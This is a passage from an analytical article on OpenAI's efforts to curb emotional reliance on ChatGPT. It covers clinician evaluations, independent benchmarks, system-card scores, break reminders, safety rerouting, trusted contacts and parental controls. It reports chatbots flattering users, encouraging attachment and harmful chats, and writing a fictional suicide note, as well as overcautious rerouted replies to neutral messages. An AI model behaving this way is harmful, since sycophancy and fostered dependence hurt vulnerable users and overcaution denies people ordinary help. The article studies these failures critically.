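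The figure is also imprecise. The sample sizes for OpenAI's three subjects add up to 1,814, which matches its statement that clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 responses, so 507 is presumably the number of responses about emotional reliance. If those were split evenly between the two models, and the clinicians disliked about a third of GPT-4o's, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 57%, allowing only for sampling error.

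### What the clinicians' disagreement implies

The clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. If their disagreements came from random errors, those errors would make an improvement look smaller than it is. Suppose each clinician misjudges 15% of replies at random, so that two of them agree about 75% of the time. If the true share of undesired replies fell from 25% to 5%, an 80% reduction, the clinicians would report a fall from 32.5% to 18.5%, a 43% reduction. In this hypothetical case, the clinicians' result and the live-traffic result could reflect the same improvement.

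There is good reason to doubt the underlying assumption that each reply has a correct rating which clinicians sometimes miss. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies to mental health prompts on several five-point scales. Their agreement was poor, between 0.09 and 0.30 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.40 is usually the minimum acceptable. Their ratings also differed in consistent directions, by up to 1.69 points. In interviews, one put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture.

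OpenAI asked for a simpler judgement, desirable or undesirable, and its clinicians may have had more similar outlooks. But the sample reply shows how differences in outlook could matter. A psychiatrist who puts safety first might want a firmer boundary and no closing question, while one who values engagement might think the question is the best part. If the same clinicians rate both models, a generally harsh rater lowers both scores and barely distorts the comparison. A difference in values distorts it more, because the retraining may have moved the model towards what one group of clinicians prefers. OpenAI could have helped by publishing each clinician's results.

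### What independent tests found

Outside researchers have tested related behaviour, but mostly on other versions of GPT-5. OpenAI retired GPT-5 Instant from ChatGPT in February 2026, which makes the October model harder to test.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, by Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, reports the test closest in time to the retraining. Most researchers reach a model through its API, the connection that programmers use, but this team also tested ChatGPT as people use it. Research assistants pasted messages into the website by hand and graded each reply. Another language model wrote the messages, playing a user drawn to conspiracies, delusions or pseudoscience. The team ran 14 conversations of 20 turns with each model on the website. GPT-4o showed three times as much negative behaviour, such as flattery and escalation, as GPT-5. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic act per turn.

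Kirgis and colleagues also found a sign that OpenAI had changed GPT-5 between August and October. In mid-August, an earlier benchmark, Spiral-Bench, recorded about ten times as much negative as positive behaviour from GPT-5's chat model on the same opening prompts. In early October the ratio was roughly reversed, while GPT-4o had barely changed. The shift fits the retraining, although OpenAI may have made other changes in those two months. The Decoder reported in August that GPT-5 was among the safest models on Spiral-Bench, but that score was presumably for its reasoning version.

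Three other tests compared GPT-4o with a later model. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) took real chats from 18 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically, and had each model write the next reply at many points. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) ran 14 scripted emotional conversations five times with each model. Futurism reported that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested the models with 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and drugs.

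| Test | Measure | GPT-4o | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and colleagues | Relationship behaviours, such as expressing romantic feelings | 36.0% | 11.1% (GPT-5.4) |
| Moore and colleagues | Sycophantic behaviours | 35.5% | About 21% (GPT-5.4) |
| Keeman and Keeman | Keeping appropriate boundaries, out of 10 | 9.91 | 9.89 (GPT-5-mini) |
| Keeman and Keeman | Detecting a crisis, out of 10 | 8.41 | 9.20 (GPT-5-mini) |
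| Keeman and Keeman | Avoiding unsafe advice, out of 10 | 9.70 | 9.28 (GPT-5-mini) |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Harmful replies to 120 prompts | 52 | 63 (GPT-5) |

The first row, which shows a 69% fall in relationship-building behaviours, is the best outside support for OpenAI's account. But OpenAI released GPT-5.4 five months after the October update, so later training may have caused part of that fall. Sycophancy only fell back to about the rate of GPT-4 Turbo, an older model. A language model did the grading, and an OpenAI grant paid for part of the work.

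Keeman and Keeman found no significant change in boundaries, which seems to contradict OpenAI. However, GPT-4o already scored 9.91 out of 10, so there was almost no room for improvement. The researchers had also instructed every model to be honest about its limitations, which may have hidden a difference. The models did differ in crisis detection. In a script about a lonely retiree who comes to depend on the AI, GPT-4o's score fell from 10 to 4 by the eighth turn, while GPT-5-mini's stayed at 9.87. The scores come from an automated product that Michael Keeman's company sells, and nobody has yet validated it against human experts.

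The campaign group's result is the most awkward for OpenAI. For example, GPT-5 agreed to write a fictional suicide note to a user's parents, while GPT-4o refused. But the difference between 63 and 52 is not large. If the replies are treated as two separate samples, chance would produce a gap at least that big about one time in six. The prompts also asked for dangerous material and did not express attachment, so GPT-5 could do worse on them and still handle emotional reliance better. Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* reports that the researchers accused OpenAI of "trading safety for engagement". GPT-5 encouraged people to continue harmful chats so often that there is some reason to worry about closing questions in general.

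An attached user is likely to write many such messages, each a little more affectionate than the last. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) imitated this by having a language model play users such as a recently widowed man of 58. The user became more attached over up to 12 turns, even if the chatbot pushed back. Six of the eight models tested encouraged the attachment significantly more than in control conversations, where the user did not escalate. The eight included GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano but not GPT-4o, so the test can't measure OpenAI's progress. Two automated judges reached opposite conclusions in 10 of 24 planned comparisons, though they ranked the conversations similarly overall.

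Moore and colleagues found that long histories also had an effect in the real chats, where adding 100 earlier messages raised the rate of relationship behaviours by about 6 percentage points. Their main test used at most 20 messages at a time and left out ChatGPT's memory of previous conversations.

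## Testing every new model for emotional reliance

On 27 October 2025 OpenAI promised to add emotional reliance to the baseline safety tests it runs on new models before release, but it didn't say what score a model would need. Search Engine Journal described a slightly stronger commitment, reporting that handling attached users well would now be a standard expectation for future models.

OpenAI has kept its promise to test new models for emotional reliance. It has published results for adults alongside every generation of ChatGPT's models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-6. But several of the models it released scored worse than the ones they replaced. The scores are reported to three decimal places but are not that precise.

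### How the first test worked

The test began as one of the Production Benchmarks. OpenAI takes a difficult conversation based on real ChatGPT use and has the model write the next reply. Another language model judges whether this reply breaks OpenAI's policies on unhealthy dependence or attachment. The score, called not_unsafe, is the share of replies that follow the policies, so 0.976 means 2.4% of replies failed.

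OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes these conversations as close to a "worst case". They are typically very long and include bad replies from earlier models. Suppose an older model has told a user over 60 messages that it understands them better than their friends do, and the user now writes that they have cancelled dinner with those friends. The easiest reply for the new model to write would continue in the same way, but to pass, it has to depart from earlier replies that look like its own.

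This is worth testing because people can continue an old conversation after ChatGPT switches to a new model. But the test is a poor guide to ordinary use, so a 5% failure rate doesn't mean that ChatGPT answers 5% of attached users badly.

OpenAI published scores from this version of the test in three cards. The Thinking models reason at length before they answer, and the Instant models usually don't.

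| Model | October 2025 card | November 2025 card | December 2025 card |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, August version | 0.507 | 0.688 | – |
| GPT-5 Instant, October version | 0.976 | 0.986 | – |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | – | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | – | – | 0.938 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | – | 0.812 | – |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | – | 0.785 | 0.785 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | – | – | 0.955 |

The August version of GPT-5 Instant failed the emotional reliance test 49.3% of the time in the October card and 31.2% in the November card, 16 days later. OpenAI had presumably changed the test, since both cards refer to the same dated version of the model. It had warned in October that the new evaluations might "evolve over time", but it didn't explain this change, which could have been to the conversations, the grader or the policy. A more lenient grader alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because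 scores in some other categories fell. For example, the October model's score on one self-harm test fell from 0.933 to 0.893.

Scores from different cards are therefore not comparable. GPT-5.1 Instant's failure rate of 5.5% is a little more than double its predecessor's rate in the October card (2.4%), but nearly four times the predecessor's rate in GPT-5.1 Instant's own card (1.4%). The proportional improvement from August to October is more consistent, at about 95% in either card.

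### The release of GPT-5.1

GPT-5.1 Instant was the first new default model after the promise, and it did worse than the model it replaced. OpenAI called this "a slight regression". The change was only about 4 percentage points, but on 1,000 conversations it would mean 55 bad replies instead of 14, which is far too large a gap to be chance. OpenAI said in October that its test had more than 1,000 conversations, but it gave no number in November.

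Measurements of live traffic during OpenAI's A/B tests also showed a regression for GPT-5.1 Instant, with low statistical confidence. OpenAI released the model, said it was investigating further, and committed to improving its behaviour.

In May OpenAI had promised that behavioural problems could block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It released this model even though failures on the offline test of emotional reliance had risen fourfold and the A/B results, if anything, also looked worse. This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because it had never said how large a problem had to be to block a launch.

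OpenAI's defence has some merit. The company built the test from cases that its models had handled badly, so a few more failures there may make little difference to most users. The live evidence was also weak, because bad replies to attached users are rare and A/B tests are relatively small. Suppose each group in an A/B test sends a million messages. At OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.03%, about 300 would show attachment. If the old model answered 5% of those badly, it would give 15 bad replies, and a model that was a third worse would give 20. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time.

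The results for GPT-5.1 Thinking give some support to this caution, since they show that a model can get worse on extreme conversations while getting better in ordinary ones. The model also did slightly worse than its predecessor on the offline evaluation, with failures rising from 18.8% to 21.5%. But it did better in live traffic, and OpenAI reported high statistical confidence in that result.

A rule that any drop in score blocks a launch would also be unworkable, because the Production Benchmarks have 13 categories and almost every new model will do worse in at least one. GPT-5.1 Instant scored lower than the October model in five categories and higher in seven. It was much harder to trick into breaking the rules, scoring 0.976 on a test of this, compared with 0.850 for the October model.

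The weakest part of OpenAI's defence is its comparison with the August model, which GPT-5.1 Instant did beat. Users had been talking to the October model for almost six weeks, so the change they experienced was from that model to GPT-5.1. OpenAI had also just shown that it could build a model with a much lower failure rate. The decision would have been easier to judge if OpenAI had set a limit in advance. For example, GPT-5.1 Instant would have narrowly exceeded a 5% limit on the failure rate of default models.

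The next Instant model, GPT-5.2 Instant, didn't recover the loss. OpenAI wrote in its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on 11 December, that the GPT-5.2 models "especially improve" on self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance. On emotional reliance, only the Thinking model improved, with its failure rate falling from 21.5% to 4.5%. In the card's table, GPT-5.2 Instant failed 6.2% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-5.1 Instant. OpenAI then replaced the test, so no later Instant model has a published score comparable with the October model's 0.986.

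### Simulated users

The replacement first appeared in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (March 2026). The model now talks to a simulated user instead of continuing an old conversation. The user, presumably played by another language model, reacts to what the model writes. OpenAI describes these users as "realistic, yet adversarial". If the model flirts or disparages the user's friends, the user can respond, and the conversation may get worse. It may also never become difficult if the model handles an early message well.

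The old test could show whether a model would continue a bad pattern but not whether it would start one. The new test is more realistic because the model's replies affect the rest of the conversation, and emotional reliance usually develops gradually.

The new test also provides less information than the old one did about how a model behaves when it takes over a conversation that has already gone wrong. OpenAI could have kept publishing both scores, and it still publishes one from fixed conversations for teenagers.

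OpenAI said it made the change because models had reached "saturation" on earlier tests, meaning they scored too close to the maximum to be told apart. That reason is not very convincing for emotional reliance, because the new test had less room for improvement from the start. GPT-5.2 Instant failed 6.2% of the time on the old test and 4.8% on the new one, and GPT-5.3 Instant failed only 0.8%.

The scores are high partly because of how OpenAI calculates them. On the old test, the grader judged only the final reply in each conversation. It now judges every reply, and the score is the share of all replies that pass. If a model behaves well for 19 replies and then tells the user to drop their friends in the 20th and final reply, that conversation would score 0 under the old method and 0.95 under the new one.

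This makes it hard to work out how many conversations go wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that each has 20 replies.

If conversations had 20 replies each and replies failed independently, a score of 0.989 would mean that 20% of conversations contained at least one bad reply, and a score of 0.961 would mean 55%. If all the failures were instead in a few conversations where every reply was bad, the figures would be 1.1% and 3.9%. OpenAI doesn't publish how long the conversations are or how the failures are distributed.

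### The scores in 2026

OpenAI has run the new test on each later generation of models, usually rerunning it on older ones for comparison. The table gives the scores for the models most people use for everyday chats.

| Model | March 2026 card | May 2026 card | August 2026 card |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.945 | 0.976 | – |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.952 | 0.992 | – |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.992 | 0.995 | 0.987 |
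| GPT-5.5 Instant | – | 0.963 | 0.965 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | – | – | 0.988 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | – | – | 0.989 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | – | – | 0.961 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August version | – | – | 0.965 |

Scores on the new test were again hard to compare between system cards. In March, GPT-5.3 Instant seemed much better than GPT-5.2 Instant, with a failure rate of 0.8% compared with 4.8%. Two months later, OpenAI reported rates of 0.5% for GPT-5.3 Instant and 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Instant, so most of the improvement had disappeared. Some of the shift may reflect real changes in the models, because OpenAI keeps updating them and takes comparison scores from their latest versions.

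OpenAI's May card, the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), also reported another drop in performance, with failures rising from 0.5% for GPT-5.3 Instant to 3.7% for the new model, but the change was not statistically significant. With 1,000 independent replies from each model, those rates would mean 5 failures against 37, a gap too large to attribute to chance. With 200, they would mean about 1 against 7, and chance would produce such a gap about 7% of the time, just above the usual cut-off of 5%. The test therefore probably carries no more information than about 200 independent replies from each model would. The actual number of replies could be much larger, since replies within one conversation tend to be good or bad together and so are not independent.

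A test this small can miss a serious deterioration, so "not statistically significant" is weak reassurance. The drop was probably real, because the original GPT-5.5 Instant still scored 2.2 points lower than GPT-5.3 Instant when OpenAI reran the test for the August card. The May update to GPT-5.5 Instant brought the score back up to 0.988. OpenAI may have fixed the problem within weeks, which is what a monitoring system should achieve, but it didn't say that emotional reliance was a reason for the update.

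The recovery lasted until August, when OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant with new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. Failures rose from 1.1% for the June update to 3.9% for Sol and 3.5% for Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes Sol as "largely comparable" to its predecessor on the simulated-user tests, apart from a statistically significant drop on self-harm. Some of the failures may be grading errors. If the grader wrongly fails 1% of acceptable replies, a perfect model would score 0.99, about the same as the June update, but this wouldn't explain why the two new models scored lower.

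For both GPT-5.5 Instant and the August models, OpenAI added that live experiments had shown no increase in undesirable replies about emotional reliance. This is relevant evidence, but it has the weakness OpenAI described in November, since an experiment too small to confirm a regression is also too small to rule one out.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes a newer testing method. The company takes a roughly representative sample of past ChatGPT conversations, has the new model rewrite the final reply in each, and grades the results. It used this method to forecast that disallowed replies on mental health would fall from 0.03% with GPT-5.5 to 0.02% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The method would suit testing for emotional reliance because it uses ordinary conversations and exposes no users to the new model. It would still miss a gradual slide into dependence, since the new model writes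 only one reply in each conversation.

The July card also has simulated-user scores for the models that reason at length. GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 0.857, GPT-5.2 Thinking 0.953 and GPT-5.4 Thinking 0.985. The score then fell to 0.915 for GPT-5.5, so its failure rate was nearly six times that of GPT-5.4 Thinking. The three GPT-5.6 models scored 0.953 (Sol), 0.976 (Terra) and 0.957 (Luna). OpenAI didn't comment on the fall or the partial recovery.

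OpenAI was still running the test on adult conversations in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm. OpenAI renamed the measure "safe" but still defines it as the share of the model's messages that don't violate OpenAI's policies. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI added to the card on 22 September, performed about as well as their GPT-5.6 counterparts.

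However, both published versions of Sol scored below the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant, so a model that improves on Sol may still fall short of the June level. Comparing each model mainly with the last one makes a slow decline easy to overlook. Readers can next check whether OpenAI is keeping its promise in the cards for the October updates to GPT-6 Sol and Luna and for GPT-6.1 Terra, which are listed on the company's *Deployment safety* page.

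### What an outsider cannot check

OpenAI doesn't publish the test conversations. In his blog post *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*, Willison complained of "vanishingly little detail" about what the Production Benchmarks test. OpenAI had a good reason to withhold the first set, which it built from real and often intimate conversations. That reason is weaker for tests with simulated users. OpenAI could publish a few of those conversations and the simulator's instructions without exposing anyone, and keep the rest secret so that nobody could train a model to pass.

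It is also unclear how much OpenAI itself trains its models on similar material. The company wrote that the simulations "have enabled continued improvements in safety performance", so it evidently uses them in development. In the December card, it admitted that it had drawn two tests of a different risk from the same data as its training, so they didn't show how a model would handle new attacks. It hasn't said whether the same is true of its emotional reliance tests.

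The policy that the grader applies is private too. The Model Spec is public, but outsiders can't tell how closely the grader follows it. For example, OpenAI's sample reply to a lonely user says the model is there "anytime", and outsiders don't know whether a reply like that would pass. If OpenAI relaxed the policy, scores would rise without any change in the models.

OpenAI hasn't published the grader's accuracy on this test either. In December it traced some failures on two other tests to grader errors. A score of 0.989 means that an automated grader found few violations of OpenAI's rules. OpenAI's clinicians often disagreed with each other, so the score can't mean that clinicians would approve of 98.9% of the replies.

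OpenAI has not published sample sizes since October 2025, and some of the test sets may be very small. In the November and December cards, the scores for a different category, personal data, were always 0.931, 0.966 or 1.000. A model would get these scores by passing 27, 28 or 29 out of 29 conversations, though larger sets could produce the same scores. OpenAI gave no margins of error for emotional reliance between October 2025 and August 2026, although it published 95% confidence intervals for some of Astra's other safety tests in September.

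The most important omission is the score a model needs to pass the emotional reliance test. OpenAI presumably has some standard, because it writes in several cards that it tests models to make sure they meet its "safety bar". Without knowing that score, outsiders can confirm that OpenAI ran the test but not that a bad result would have changed anything. The best evidence that it would is a model that OpenAI delayed or retrained because of its score, and the company does not appear to have announced one.

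## Break reminders, rerouting and trusted contacts

Besides retraining and testing its models, OpenAI built safeguards around them that can interrupt a session, send a message to a different model or alert someone the user knows. It announced the first, a reminder to take breaks, on 4 August 2025 in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025).

### The break reminder

The reminder is a pop-up that appears during long sessions. Under the words "Just checking in", it reads, "You've been chatting a while — is this a good time for a break?" The user can click "Keep chatting" or "This was helpful". Neither button is labeled as a way to stop, and "This was helpful" could refer to either the reminder or the chat.

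OpenAI kept this promise by starting to show the reminder on the day of the post. But it does not appear to have disclosed how long a session must last before the reminder appears, and it said it would keep adjusting the timing. In May 2026, it wrote even more vaguely in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* that ChatGPT may suggest a break "in some situations" after extended use.

Session length is also a rough guide to who needs a break. Someone who opens ChatGPT twelve times a day for ten minutes each time uses it for two hours and may never see the reminder, while a student who works on an essay for three hours probably will.

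VICE called the pop-up a nice touch but pointed out that users can easily dismiss it. Engadget's *ChatGPT will now remind you to take breaks, following mental health concerns* compared it to the reminders on some Nintendo consoles. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use*, having seen no data, doubted that the pop-up would work and suggested that it gave OpenAI some protection from criticism.

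OpenAI has not published data on how well the break reminders work. In its post of 27 October 2025, it listed them among the measures it had taken but gave no separate figure for their effect. Counting everyone who stops after seeing a reminder would overstate its effect, because some of them would have stopped anyway. For example, if 10% of people who have chatted for two hours would stop within five minutes without a reminder, and 12% stop with one, the reminder adds only 2 percentage points, a sixth of the total. OpenAI could measure the real effect by withholding the reminder from a random group of users, and it would also need to check whether the people who stopped came back an hour later.

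Research on similar prompts is limited and not very encouraging. *Wearable AR for Restorative Breaks* (2026) compared four kinds of work break, including a plain reminder and an interactive story in augmented reality, with 16 participants. Nine ranked the reminder last for long-term use. Some found it monotonous and easy to ignore, and said its countdown made them anxious about time. The study did not involve chatbots and mostly recorded preferences, so it is weak evidence about ChatGPT. But it gives some reason to expect the pop-up to lose its effect on the people who see it most often, who presumably include the heaviest users.

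A break reminder could also hurt someone. Some policymakers now require notices that tell users at regular intervals that a chatbot isn't human, and *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026) discusses the worry that these can cause emotional harm. A suggestion to take a break is milder, but someone talking to ChatGPT at three in the morning because nobody else is awake may take it as a hint to leave.

The reminder probably helps people who have lost track of time, and they can dismiss it with one click. OpenAI gives up little by showing it, since the company also tracks how often people return, and someone who takes a break can return tomorrow. The reminder is unlikely to do much for a person who knows how long they have been chatting and prefers it to seeing friends. A limit that users set for themselves would be harder to dismiss. OpenAI lets parents choose hours when a teenager can't use ChatGPT,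 but its *ChatGPT release notes* from September 2025 to October 2026 list no equivalent for adults.

### Leaving personal decisions to the user

In the same August post, OpenAI promised new behaviour for "high-stakes personal decisions". Its example was a user who asks, "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" OpenAI said ChatGPT should help the user think the decision through, by asking questions and weighing pros and cons, rather than give an answer. It said the change would arrive "soon", and in October it put a similar rule into the Model Spec.

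9to5Mac liked the idea but noted that a user who dislikes an answer can keep prompting ChatGPT until the answer changes. The Decoder reported a deeper objection, that ChatGPT often affirms what users already think. Asking questions doesn't entirely solve this, because ChatGPT has only the user's account of the relationship. If the user has spent an hour complaining about their boyfriend, a list of pros and cons based on those complaints will favour leaving him, even if ChatGPT never recommends it.

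The rule would also be wrong for some users, such as someone whose boyfriend is violent. Most friends would give that person a firmer answer than a balanced list. OpenAI's short description of the rule includes no exception for such cases, though its models may well make one.

The press reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had warned internally about firm relationship advice, so ChatGPT may not have followed the rule reliably. OpenAI is developing a relationship test, and the scores would show how common such advice is if the company publishes them.

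### How rerouting works

OpenAI announced rerouting on 2 September 2025 in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*. If a detection system finds signs of acute distress in a conversation, a router sends the user's message to a reasoning model such as GPT-5 Thinking, whichever model the user picked. For example, a user who has chosen GPT-4o might write that they can't see a way forward and get a reply from GPT-5 Thinking in the same conversation. The router chooses a model for each message separately, so GPT-4o may answer the next one.

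OpenAI expected reasoning models to do better because it trains them with a method it calls deliberative alignment, which teaches a model the text of safety rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers. The company wrote that, in its tests, these models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to trick.

OpenAI's later scores partly support this for emotional reliance. GPT-5 Thinking did better than the August version of GPT-5 Instant but much worse than the retrained October version, so retraining the fast model helped far more than switching to the slow one. On 3 October, OpenAI switched conversations showing distress to GPT-5 Instant. It wrote in that day's release note that the model now handled distress as well as GPT-5 Thinking and would give users a quicker reply. The original plan to use reasoning models had lasted about a month.

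Rerouting single messages suits a sudden crisis better than emotional reliance. An attached user might get one careful reply about the value of other people and then GPT-4o's usual warmth in the next. When someone becomes dependent over several months, most of their messages would probably not look like acute distress.

### The complaints of autumn 2025

In late September users noticed that ChatGPT was answering some of their messages with a model they hadn't chosen. Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that many of them were paying customers, that they couldn't turn the switching off, and that it was hard to tell when it happened. One user complained of "silent overrides, secret safety routers and a model picker that's now basically UI theater".

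The router also seemed to switch models for much more than acute distress. The Decoder described a technical review by a user called Lex, who found that it often sent harmless emotional or personal messages, and questions about the model's own persona or awareness, to a stricter model labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety". A user who asked GPT-4o whether it was conscious could get the answer from a different model without knowing it.

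The Decoder also reported practical complaints from neurodivergent people and people under stress, who had used ChatGPT to organise their thoughts or get through the day. They got overcautious replies to neutral remarks, and the changes made the tool harder to use for people who rely on stability.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded on 28 September in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. He confirmed that OpenAI was testing a safety router and said it might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". That was much broader than "acute distress", the example OpenAI had given four weeks earlier. He added that the switches were temporary and applied to one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if a user asked. He did not offer a visible notice or a way to opt out.

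Refusing an opt-out is defensible because the people most likely to use one would include those most attached to GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI had admitted in August sometimes failed to recognise delusion and emotional dependency. False alarms are also hard to avoid because the messages that should be rerouted are rare, which is also why attached users are hard to count. OpenAI estimates that at most about 90 in every 100,000 messages show signs of suicidal thinking, psychosis, mania or attachment. If a router caught 90% of these and wrongly rerouted just 0.5% of the rest, it would reroute about 81 messages correctly and 500 by mistake, so roughly six in seven rerouted messages would be harmless. Each mistake usually does little harm, perhaps giving the user a stiffer reply than they wanted.

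Not telling users about the switch is harder to defend. Users can't ask about a switch they don't suspect, and a small label under the reply would have told them. OpenAI may have feared that a label would make a distressed person feel judged. It evidently came to think it could give such a message tactfully, since its later trusted contact feature tells users when the system has flagged their conversation.

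Rerouting has continued since OpenAI retired the models that users complained about losing. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. It also stopped automatically switching users to reasoning models for harder questions, on the Free and Go plans in December 2025 and on Plus and Pro in September 2026. In the September note, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety purposes". It didn't mention safety switching in the December note. OpenAI has not published an estimate of how much rerouting improved replies.

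### Trusted contacts

OpenAI included connections to trusted contacts in its 120-day plan of September 2025 and wanted to launch as much of the plan as possible that year. It began rolling out the feature on 7 May 2026, about four months after the 120 days ended.

An adult user can choose one other adult as a trusted contact in the settings, and that person must accept an invitation within a week. If an automated system later detects that the user may be talking about suicide in a way that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the exchange. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact gets a short message by email, text or WhatsApp, or in the app. OpenAI aims to finish each review in under an hour.

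The message to the trusted contact gives only the general reason and includes no part of the chat. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* includes a sample message, which states that the user discussed suicide in a potentially worrying way and gives advice on how to help. The company warns that the feature is not an emergency service. Human review makes sense because a false alarm can frighten a relative and embarrass the user, which is much worse than an unwanted change of model.

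The main weakness of trusted contacts is that users have to set the feature up in advance. In September, Chatterjee (2026) reported in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* that the setup might be challenging for someone in crisis. OpenAI does not appear to have published how many people have enrolled. If 1% of users had enrolled, and suicidal users were as likely to enrol as anyone else, the feature would cover about 12,000 of the 1.2 million people who show explicit signs of suicidal planning in a week.

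Trusted contacts help with emotional reliance only indirectly. Attachment to ChatGPT doesn't trigger a notification, however exclusive it becomes, and it probably shouldn't, since an adult's preference for a chatbot is not a good reason to alert a relative. A user who is emotionally reliant and also has a problem that does trigger a notification could benefit if a worried friend got in touch. But users have to nominate a contact, and those who have withdrawn furthest from other people may have no one to choose.

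### Safety summaries

A week later, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described a way to carry warning signs from one conversation to another. Without those signs, a question in a new chat can look harmless even if the user mentioned suicide in an earlier one.

A model trained for safety reasoning now writes short factual notes about such moments, called safety summaries. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they bear on a serious safety concern. The company also trained its models to notice danger that builds up within a single long conversation. It reported these increases in safe responses on deliberately difficult internal tests:

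| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI didn't give the starting rates or say whether these are relative changes or percentage points. For example, a 50% improvement would raise a 40% safe-response rate to 60% if the change is relative, or to 90% if it is in percentage points.

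The summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. The accuracy score is decent but leaves room for errors, and a mistaken summary could make ChatGPT overcautious in later chats. In ordinary conversations, OpenAI found no meaningful difference in users' preferences between replies written with and without the summaries.

OpenAI built the summaries for self-harm and harm to others. It wrote that it might try similar methods for biology and cybersecurity, but it didn't mention emotional reliance, and it announced no such extension in its release notes up to 30 October 2026. The omission is unfortunate, because a summary of three months of chats might show that an attached user has stopped mentioning friends, while a single evening's chat would not.

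Caution is justified because keeping a file on someone's loneliness is intrusive, and notes that OpenAI deletes after a short time wouldn't show a slow change. A wrong guess could also lead ChatGPT to keep bringing up the user's social life when they ask for something unrelated, such as a recipe.

However, ChatGPT already remembers a lot about its users for other purposes. In May and June 2026 OpenAI upgraded the ordinary memory feature to make replies more personal and "continuous over time", and doubled the memory capacity for paying users. ChatGPT may therefore remember more and more about an attached user's life. OpenAI had linked this kind of memory to over-reliance in 2024, but the system that looks for danger across conversations isn't designed to detect attachment.

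## Protecting teenagers: parental controls, distress alerts and age prediction

Adults decide whether ChatGPT may involve anyone else in a crisis. For teenagers, OpenAI gave parents some control, built distress alerts that go to parents, and began estimating which users are under 18. It launched the parental controls on 29 September 2025, keeping its promise to release them within a month.

### How the parental controls work

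A parent and a teenager aged 13 or over first link their accounts. Either can invite the other, who has to accept. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), linking automatically turns on a filter that reduces graphic content, viral challenges, extreme beauty ideals, and sexual, romantic or violent role-play. Only the parent can turn this filter off.

Parents can also set quiet hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off voice mode, memory or image generation, and keep their child's conversations out of model training. OpenAI had promised a way to disable chat history, but its list of controls at launch doesn't include one.

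Quiet hours are probably the most useful of these against emotional reliance, since they can stop a teenager from talking to ChatGPT at two in the morning. Turning off memory may also help, since OpenAI has linked memory to over-reliance. Turning off voice mode is less likely to help much, since people who typed in the trial with MIT ended up slightly more dependent than people who talked.

Parents can't read their teenagers' conversations. Thurrott, a technology news site, reported at launch that teenagers can unlink their accounts at any time, though ChatGPT then notifies the parent. A teenager can presumably avoid the controls without triggering that notification by logging out or opening a second account with a false date of birth.

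### How well the controls hold up

Olson (2025), a Bloomberg columnist, wrote shortly before the launch that the new limits should be difficult for children to get around. The Family Online Safety Institute's *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls* describes early tests using a simulated teenager's account. Some safeguards worked as intended, but the institute found significant gaps, including delayed enforcement and exposure to risky content.

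Movieguide, a family film-review site, reported that ChatGPT sometimes generated images after a parent had turned that feature off. It also reported that ChatGPT still discussed self-harm and eating disorders with teenagers, though it had begun to suggest professional help. The first problem is a malfunction, but the second complaint is weaker, because a teenager may not raise self-harm with anyone else if ChatGPT simply refuses to discuss it.

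Common Sense Media, a group that rates technology for families, advised OpenAI on the controls. Robbie Torney, the group's head of AI programs, called them "a good starting point" in OpenAI's launch post. *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, by Torney and Radesky, says the group later found gaps and rated ChatGPT "High Risk" overall and an "Unacceptable Risk" for mental health support. It adds that parental controls don't help most families, because people don't understand them or don't adopt them. OpenAI does not appear to have published how many families have linked their accounts.

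### From a warning sign to a parent's phone

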